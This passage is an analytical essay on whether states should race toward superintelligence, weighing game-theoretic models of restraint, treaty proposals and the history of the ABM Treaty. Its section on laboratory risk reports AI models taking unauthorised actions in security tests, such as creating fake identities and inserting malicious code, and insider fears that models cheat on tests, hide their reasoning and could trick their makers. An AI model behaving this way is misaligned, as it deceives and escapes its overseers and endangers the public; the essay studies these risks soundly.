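Some supporters of racing reply that going slower would not help much. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, these supporters argue that researchers learn most about safety from the most capable systems and that future systems may do safety research themselves, so a slowdown would delay both. Amodei also found slowing down pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. But Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research and thinks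 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### How a small lead could grow

The case for racing depends on a lead in AI turning into military dominance. Its supporters start from the intelligence recursion, which could widen a small lead.

Evidence from 2026 makes this easier to believe than it was when Aschenbrenner wrote. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, the length of task AI can handle reliably was doubling about every four months. Models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and later reached twelve hours. At a four-month doubling time, a country six and a half months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's AI can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks more than nine times as long.

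Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and prepared defences. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

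If military technology advanced ten times faster than normal, a lead of two or three years would match the one in the Gulf War, but a lead of six and a half months would be worth only about five and a half years of normal progress. For the shorter lead to match the Gulf War's, progress would have to run roughly 37 to 55 times faster than normal, in producing finished weapons as well as designing them.

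### Why a lead might not become dominance

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive even without any factories, because the first superintelligences could hack into and shut down a rival's forces. Their success would depend on how well the rival has protected its networks. Most other weapons would take longer to matter, for the reasons Mazarr and Fearon give.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, which might prove unworkable in some cases. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slight advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. China is strong in several of these areas, and Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it built about as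 much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

Rivals can also stay close behind the leader. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could steal a finished model or the most important research ideas, some of which a person could explain in an hour-long call. Copying from a model's outputs is easier still. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that following American companies closely halves China's delay.

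Delaney notes that a stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips. With about seven times China's AI computing power, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of the same model, so China could match the quality of American AI through theft but still not run as many copies. A government that wants a decisive lead therefore has to secure its models and restrict its rival's chips, and each measure gives the rival more reason to fear it.

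Even a state with a decisive advantage might not use it. Delaney distinguishes such an advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let the United States get its way with almost no sacrifice or risk. If the advantage were only decisive, a confrontation with China could still divert resources from rapid economic growth, sacrifice trade and put some American cities at risk. A decisive advantage might therefore be worth less to the winner than the slogans imply, though a Chinese government could not count on the United States holding back.

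Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AGI does not bring complete domination, losing the race would be much less terrible, because the other countries together could resist the winner and might eventually catch up. The race would also have no end point and would become ordinary competition, like competition over economic growth. They add that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that no country can be certain of this, and its own choices affect what the opponent does.

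In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that governments that expect one winner to take everything concentrate on winning and neglect ways to keep the race stable. Frelinger adds that fears about the future make countries behave unpredictably even before anyone has built the technology.

### A faster race to end the uncertainty

In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Kreps defends faster AI development but does not defend the pursuit of dominance. Kreps argues that speed would shorten the dangerous period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Once AGI arrived, it might also help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

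The argument requires what Kreps calls moderate transparency. Governments would need to see test results, the scale of training and how much computing power and energy projects use, but not the designs. Kreps admits that this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival hides may fall behind. A government racing for a decisive lead has more reason than most to hide this information.

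Transparency could also have a drawback that Kreps does not consider. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know more about one another's abilities take more risks, because those in a close race know exactly how close it is. Better information might therefore make a mistaken attack less likely but an accident more likely.

Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Shortening two decades of suspicion would be a large gain, but the acceleration Amodei describes suggests that AGI is much closer and that racing would save much less time. If a faster race halved the period of uncertainty but doubled the danger in each remaining year, the total danger would be about the same.

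Brundage, in the same collection, gives reasons to expect the danger to grow each year. In about 2023, companies sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a model. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so first.

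## Agreeing not to build

Tunnels can keep out a rival's saboteurs, and hidden submarines can preserve the power to retaliate, but neither protects a state from losing control of its own AI. A long lead gives a state more time to work on this danger but does not remove it. If loss of control is likely enough, a state does better not to build superintelligence even if nobody could stop it from doing so, and the same is true of its rival. Self-interest alone could then lead both to keep an agreement not to build.

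### Taking the racers at their word

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race a threat to every state in it, through war, loss of control and the concentration of power. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only if states know this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions, which supporters of racing already hold, without defending them.

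A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent has good reason to attack the project while it still can, which makes war likely. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race. The leader might hide its progress, which they think implausible for such a large project, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might not attack because it still hopes to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough for six months of safety checks may also be long enough to convince China that it has lost.

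Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower a great power's armed forces could, if it escaped, also overpower those of the state that built it. They do not estimate the chance of losing control, but they think the conditions that would produce a decisive advantage also make an escape more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to copy the leader or interfere, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap, which would give researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control.

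Winning the race could also destroy what the winner meant to defend, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence that could dominate the world could use it to dominate their own country too. A race would push them to build it quickly and in secret. This danger should worry American voters, but it may not worry the people who would hold the power, so it is a poor basis for predicting what a government will do. The danger of war depends on how the rival reacts. Losing control of the superintelligence is the only one of these dangers that would threaten a government even if its rival did nothing and its own officials were content with their power, so the case for mutual restraint depends mostly on how likely and how bad that loss of control would be.

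Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so an agreement could work even with very imperfect inspection. But the threshold is this low because the payoff for both holding back is so much larger than the payoff for racing alone, and a supporter of racing would dispute that gap.

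They also describe a government that races for good reasons. It thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. By its estimates, racing carries a 10% risk of ruin and holding back carries a 20% risk, so it races. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building one below 10%.

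### How much risk is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, gives a formula for the risk at which restraint becomes worthwhile. Let W be the value of winning with the AI under control, D the damage if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. If neither state builds, each gets 0. A state that builds alone can expect

(1 − q)W − qD.

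Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when this is below 0, which means when

q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The sabotage game gave the same formula, plus a term for the cost of hardening.

A state cannot be beaten by a rival that is holding back, so the harm of being beaten does not enter the calculation. Hunter Ash, whose version of the breakout argument the post answers, wrote that restraint fails unless the risk of disaster is "well north of 50%". That would be right only for someone who thought disaster would be at most as bad as victory would be good.

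Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible".

The threshold is only a minimum, however. At exactly that level of risk, holding back is worthwhile only for a state that is certain its rival will hold back too. In the post's model, a state loses W if it is defeated, and two racers are equally likely to win. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least (1 − q)W/(qD).

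| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no amount is enough | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | 26% | 2% |

If a leader in the middle column raised the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the confidence they needed in the rival would fall from 100% to below 50%. Modest changes in how leaders see the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as a large improvement in inspection.

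### Four strategic worlds

The post treats the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead, and theirs is the model that produced the Subversion outcome. It has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
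- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of winning safely, and it can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty covers doubts about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. When it is low, a small advantage almost settles the race. When it is high, the race is closer to a lottery.

Each state either races or pauses. Pausing in this model means taking every precaution, so one of the states may still build superintelligence, but without risk. Racing makes a state faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins.

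Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of experts. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control, while the median estimate for human extinction was about 5%. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. So 15% is a reasonable guess at the danger of a race, but the assumption that a pause removes the danger entirely tilts the model in favour of pausing.

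There are four possible worlds, depending on which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that neither state would want to change its own choice. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table uses the formulas in the paper's appendix to show where each world begins in a race where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, at 0.1. The leader's advantage is measured on the same scale as the speed a state gains by racing, which is 0.15. The other figures are the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

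| Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Close rivals are tempted to race because racing can decide who wins. If two states are evenly matched, one that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A leader that is 95% likely to win without racing would gain almost nothing from it and would take on a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it pauses.

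Roussel and colleagues conclude that Preemption dominates when the rivals are nearly level, but their formulas suggest a more complicated result. Mutual racing is hardest to escape when the rivals are exactly equal, since it remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9. But equal rivals can also keep a mutual pause most easily, from a cost of only 1.6, because neither is a desperate laggard. A lead of just 0.1 raises that threshold to 2.8. Evenly matched states therefore have the most to gain from trusting each other.

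Uncertainty about the technology favours a pause, because sprinting then gives less of an advantage. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, racing against an equal that pauses raises the chance of winning only to 68%, while the 15% risk stays the same. A mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6, and becomes the only stable outcome at 2.2 instead of 8.9. The acceleration of 2026 may thus have had opposite effects, making the danger more vivid but also making governments surer that superintelligence is possible and that they know how to get there.

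A smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier to keep. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can keep the pause once the cost reaches 0.8. This is another reason to protect nuclear forces and society against a rival's victory.

### Leaders who would take the gamble

All of these thresholds depend on what leaders want, and some leaders may value winning very highly. One reader of the August post suggested that the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values, a gain that might outweigh the loss from extinction. A ruler might also hope that superintelligence would cure ageing, and fear dying before it arrives if it is delayed. If W is larger than D, the threshold rises above 50%.

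The post replies that few government leaders think this way about the far future or life extension, though company heads might. That seems right about the far future, but a milder attitude is enough to cause trouble. For a leader who thinks disaster is three times as bad as victory is good, restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is above 25%, which is more than most of the company heads have admitted to.

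Fear of disaster can even be a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a player has to go first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a government counts disaster as a loss of 50, and thinks its own AI would be safe 90% of the time and its rival's only 80%. The difference adds 5 to the value of building first, and it grows as the disaster gets worse. Two governments that each consider the other reckless would both feel this pressure. But the premium exists only if the rival is going to build, so a government that feels it strongly should also value an agreement that stops the rival.

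### Getting out of a race that has begun

A stag hunt still has an equilibrium in which everyone hunts hares. In the post's model, a state whose rival races does better by (1 − q)W if it races too, however bad a disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches its bleak result in the same way, but the paper says it describes a race already under way, while more hopeful models describe the choice before a race starts.

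Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one state binds itself to stop if the other does. They admit that no realistic promise would outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they expect an agreement to depend mainly on inspection. Sharing the benefits would also help, because if the loser were sure of 40%, the winner would get only 20 percentage points more. But a promise to share is hard to enforce after one side has won, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weakness.

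*Against racing to AGI* adds that an agreement also provides the main benefit of racing, which is preventing a rival from dominating. A government that worries about Chinese superintelligence does not have to build its own if it can be confident that China is not building one.

### A rival that keeps going

Subversion is a more practical worry for whichever state is ahead, because a pause may let the other catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) offer a partial answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two profit-seeking companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change how fast it develops AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the more advanced system exceeds what safety research can handle.

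They find that restraint can work even if the laggard races. The leader slows to the speed of safety research, the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both advance at the safe pace. The laggard adds no danger while catching up, because the risk depends on the most advanced system. The leader gives up its lead but avoids the risk of disaster.

Whether companies race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, they race. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because even a company whose rival is racing gains by slowing down for a while.

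Faster safety research makes restraint easier because it brings the safe pace closer to racing speed, so a smaller danger is enough to make racing unattractive. With the profit figures in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a danger that stays constant above the safe level, the middle zone runs from 0.5 to 1 disasters per unit of time if safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and from 0.1 to 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths of that speed.

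In the model, the leader has to let its rival draw level, which Washington has so far refused to do. American policy restricts China's chips, and Amodei wants a slowdown only if Beijing does not overtake the United States. A rival could draw level without overtaking, but a government watching its lead disappear might not trust its rival to stop there, especially if companies keep their best systems hidden. If safety research is already far behind, the leader in the model never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach early.

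### How governments and laboratories rate the risk

Leaders act on the risk they perceive, and the people closest to the technology became more worried during 2026. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change of thinking in the laboratories. By August, Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during security tests, including attempts to create fake identities and insert malicious code into a public software project.

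OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

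On 24 November, Axios reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their fears that training by reward can teach a system to cheat on its tests and that the most advanced systems increasingly hide their reasoning. Some insiders think their companies can fix these problems, while others want training to stop. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, expects systems smarter than their makers to "be able to trick us successfully".

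Anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees. But the dispute they describe is about the remedy, and neither company denied there was a problem. Anthropic said it might hold back models to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same week that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

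Governments have moved less. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

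Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement on human control of military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Even so, Bessent described a technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

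Both governments therefore take loss of control seriously enough to talk about it, but neither has given up anything to prevent it. They may think the risk is below the threshold, or they may think it is above the threshold but not trust each other. Their behaviour so far fits both explanations. The remedy would be better evidence of the danger in the first case and better inspection in the second. In May, Roussel and colleagues saw fear of uncontrolled AI rising in open letters, polls and summits since 2023, but still judged that there was limited room for a moratorium.

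### Drawing the line earlier

Two governments that wanted to stop building advanced AI would have to agree on where to draw the line. MIRI prefers earlier red lines than MAIM's, at chip manufacture and large data centres. These are meant to prevent all development of advanced AI until it is safe, not only the most dangerous step.

In a 2023 article for TIME, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets out rules for one. It would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a common Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that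 brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Its members would put pressure on other countries through export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

Drawing the line early makes mistakes less dangerous. A company caught with 100 unregistered chips is probably a long way from superintelligence, so inspectors have time to ask questions and governments can start with sanctions. But a state that discovers a rival already running automated research may feel it has only days to decide whether to attack.

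A limit set that early also covers much more ordinary work. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They want one that covers only the largest projects, which are easier to identify. MIRI's limit would reach universities and small companies. Yet a treaty limited to giant projects would become less effective as the same work came to need fewer chips. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, in five years 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 today. MIRI's draft lets its members change the thresholds for this reason, but each reduction would bring more harmless users under inspection.

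The proposals also differ on enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a race may be enough to enforce an agreement, which is plausible if every leader has the preferences of a stag hunt. A leader who puts the risk of losing control at 2% does not have those preferences, and would need to expect that cheating would fail or leave them worse off. MIRI's early line is designed for that leader too, but it would make everyone else wait longer for the medicines and other benefits of advanced AI.

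## What missile defence showed

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build missile defences that could have protected their own people. The treaty left nearly every city on both sides open to nuclear attack, and it lasted thirty years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take it as the model for leaving data centres unfortified. Its value as a model depends on how much protection the two governments thought they were giving up, which declassified papers now make fairly clear.

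### What a shield does to the other side

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, built nuclear policy around "assured destruction", the guarantee of retaliation on which MAD rests. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) counted more than 2,200 weapons on American alert forces. He estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

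If Moscow wanted its missile shield to let through no more than 400 of those weapons, the shield would need to be more or less effective depending on who fired first.

| Share of the 2,200 weapons that a Soviet first strike destroys | Weapons left to retaliate | Share of these that the shield must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 82% |
| Half | 1,100 | 64% |
| Four-fifths | 440 | 9% |

The first-strike figures in the table are invented. Most American missile submarines were hidden at sea, so nobody in 1967 could have destroyed four-fifths of the force. But the table shows why even a shield that stops only some missiles makes MAD less stable. The other country has to plan for the bottom row, even if the country building the shield doesn't intend to strike first.

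Interceptors around missile silos protect a country's ability to retaliate, as hardening the silos does, but leave its cities exposed. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from late 1966, treats defending missiles and defending cities as separate purposes. It rejects a shield for cities against a heavy Soviet attack. It treats a limited system, at about $4 billion, as more reasonable because it might save 200 to 300 land-based missiles, intercept a missile launched by accident, and hold American deaths from a 75-missile Chinese attack below two million.

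The new Spartan interceptor could reach more than 400 nautical miles, so Spartans placed beside a silo field would also have protected distant towns. About a dozen batteries would have given some cover to the whole country. A Soviet planner who saw the first few being built could not know whether the Americans would stop there.

### McNamara and Kosygin

McNamara objected to defending cities because the protection would not last. In one briefing he estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion shield and Moscow did not respond, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet people and the Soviet reply would kill only 15 million Americans. Moscow would therefore have to add missiles until it could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would have to expand the shield in response. He expected this cycle to continue for two decades. The White House's *Meeting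 with the President* (1967) records that Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, put the objection more bluntly, telling Johnson that missile defences would raise casualties.

British ministers put the case against missile defence to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in London in February 1967. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what sort of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. He conceded that one side's defences encourage the other side to build more missiles, and that shields were very costly. But he said that if every country could perfect a shield, nuclear war would be neutralised, whereas money saved on shields would go into more missiles.

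Over lunch on 23 June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara proposed to Kosygin that both sides limit offensive and defensive weapons. According to Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin thought the plan was to stop only missile defences, and he wanted to discuss the whole arms race. That afternoon Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later he again refused to discuss defences alone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

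Part of the trouble was the setting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later said privately that Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin alone rather than in front of a large group. His remark is recorded in a letter in the National Security Archive (1967), a collection of declassified documents. According to the letter, the lunch broke up before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin also indicated that Soviet officials had been arguing among themselves about the question for some time, and that the military raised technical objections a diplomat could not answer.

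McNamara then weakened his own case in September 1967 by announcing that the United States would deploy a light missile defence against China. In the same speech, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he warned that a heavy defence would push the Soviets to build enough missiles to offset it.

### How the treaty came about

The Americans who signed the treaty did not initially believe in mutual vulnerability. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He feared that the prospect of worse retaliation would make a president less resolute in a crisis. Nixon wanted a twelve-site system called Safeguard, partly to protect missile silos.

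Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2001 show how weak the administration's position on the Safeguard missile defence system was. Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. In early 1971, two of Kissinger's own staff estimated that four sites would save only about ten land-based missiles in the worst case they foresaw for 1979. In August 1971, Kissinger admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites. He was asking for them because the administration had already asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

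The Soviets also had doubts about missile defence. In April 1970 the Americans offered, perhaps expecting a refusal, to limit each side to defending its capital. The Soviet delegation showed interest and held to that position from then on. That summer the CIA noted that the Soviets had greatly scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognised that an attacker could overwhelm or exhaust the defence. The Americans then tried to trade four of their own sites for the one at Moscow, which the Soviet negotiators found absurd.

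The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* sets out the resulting terms. Neither side could defend its whole territory. Each could have two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a wider shield. Each site could hold up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. In 1974 they agreed to cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept the one around Moscow, and the Americans kept one at a missile field in North Dakota until Congress phased it out.

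The parties checked compliance mostly by satellite, and agreed not to interfere with one another's satellites or conceal things from them. The reliance on satellites explains some of the treaty's odder rules, such as the bans on mobile launchers, on launchers that fire several interceptors and on rapid reloading. With any of these, counting launchers by satellite would not have revealed how many interceptors a state could fire. The treaty also banned testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and it required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outwards, where they would be little help in defending the interior.

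A joint commission handled complaints but could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The hardest case came in 1983, when American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Verification worked, since the Americans found the radar years before anyone could have used it, but getting the Soviets to comply took six years. A state that finds a rival's AI project in breach might not have six months to get the rival to comply.

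### The argument for shields

Kosygin's moral objection had American supporters. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, thought it perverse to protect missiles and leave people as hostages. *For the ABM* (Brennan, 1969) argues that both superpowers should build massive shields to save lives rather than add more offensive weapons. His best-known line, quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*, is "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians". He is also usually credited with the acronym MAD, which he meant as a criticism.

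Brennan also had a strategic argument. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) describes critics who thought an enemy fears coming out of a war worse off than its opponent, and cares less about the absolute number of its own dead. If a shield meant the United States would recover and the Soviet Union would not, Moscow would have a strong reason not to attack. And a threat to destroy both countries is hard to believe when the quarrel is over an ally. The weakness is that this reasoning works for whichever side is ahead, so two governments that both follow it will each want to be the one that recovers.

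President Reagan took up the life-saving version in March 1983, when he called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The treaty banned testing such defences in space, so the administration's lawyers reinterpreted it to permit the tests. Negotiators who had helped to write the treaty objected, and the Clinton administration later restored the stricter reading. In 1985 the arms negotiator Paul Nitze set two criteria for SDI: the defences had to survive attack, and adding to them had to cost less than the missiles needed to beat them. SDI cost about $30 billion over a decade and produced no defence that met both criteria.

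In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Glaser doubted that the superpowers would be safer than under MAD even if SDI succeeded and both had perfect shields. Neither side could be sure that its shield would stay perfect, so each would work to get through the other's and fear that the other had already found a way through its own. A conventional war would also look less dangerous to start without the threat of nuclear escalation.

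Glaser worries that small advances matter much more when both sides are well defended. If each side can land 2,000 warheads on the other, a secret advance that lets one side land another 20 makes no practical difference. But the same advance against perfect shields would let one government threaten twenty cities while its own remained safe. Defence would therefore have to dominate offence by a wide and lasting margin for the balance to be stable, and that margin is unlikely to last when both rivals are spending heavily to find gaps in each other's shields.

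SDI blocked an arms agreement while it was still a research programme. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to abolish ballistic missiles and talked about giving up nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev did not believe him. A year later Gorbachev had dropped the condition and signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. By then the physicist Andrei Sakharov was telling Soviet audiences that SDI would be a "Maginot Line in space", an expensive barrier that an attacker could get round cheaply. Moscow had come to take SDI less seriously and no longer thought that restricting it was worth giving up a treaty.

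### After the treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002. His administration said it needed protection against the long-range missiles that North Korea and Iraq might build, and that the treaty hindered tests. Russia disagreed but did not rush to rearm. In May 2002, the two countries signed a new treaty to cut their deployed warheads.

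Limited defences of this kind raise a different problem from the one that worried McNamara, because North Korea can hardly hope to restore a balance with the United States. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) examines how a small shield would change the behaviour of the state behind it. The paper treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of disaster until one gives way. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares such a contest to an auction with bids in risk, and conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide. A shield lets the protected state take greater risks, which makes it more likely to get its way. Unless the shield is very good, the state may also become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

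An example with invented numbers shows why. Without a shield, a government willing to run a 2% risk of losing a city can accept a 2% chance that its enemy launches a missile. With a shield that stops half of all missiles, it can accept a 4% chance of a launch. Its cities are then no safer than before, because the government has used all the shield's benefit to pursue a tougher policy. If officials believe the shield stops 90% of missiles when it really stops half, they will accept a 20% chance of a launch and unknowingly run a 10% risk of losing the city.

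Russia responded slowly and in an unusual way. Fearon notes that worries about American defences seem to have contributed to Russian work on weapons that avoid missile defences altogether. One is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances and might be stationed on the seabed. McNamara would have expected Russia to find a way around the defences, but none of the old limits on missiles and launchers covered this kind of weapon.

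The American shield was still small, with 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, when Trump announced a much larger one in January 2025. The new programme, now called Golden Dome, was meant to stop attacks from Russia and China as well as from weaker states. Trump said that May that it would cost $175 billion and take about three years.

Technical assessments from the same year were much less hopeful. The plan relies on interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the few minutes while their engines burn, before they can release decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 study from the American Physical Society, estimated that stopping ten modern North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. That is about 1,600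 for each missile, so stopping a hundred launched at once would take about 160,000. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system that could stop just one or two North Korean missiles at $161 billion to $542 billion over twenty years, and nobody is close to meeting Nitze's test against Russia.

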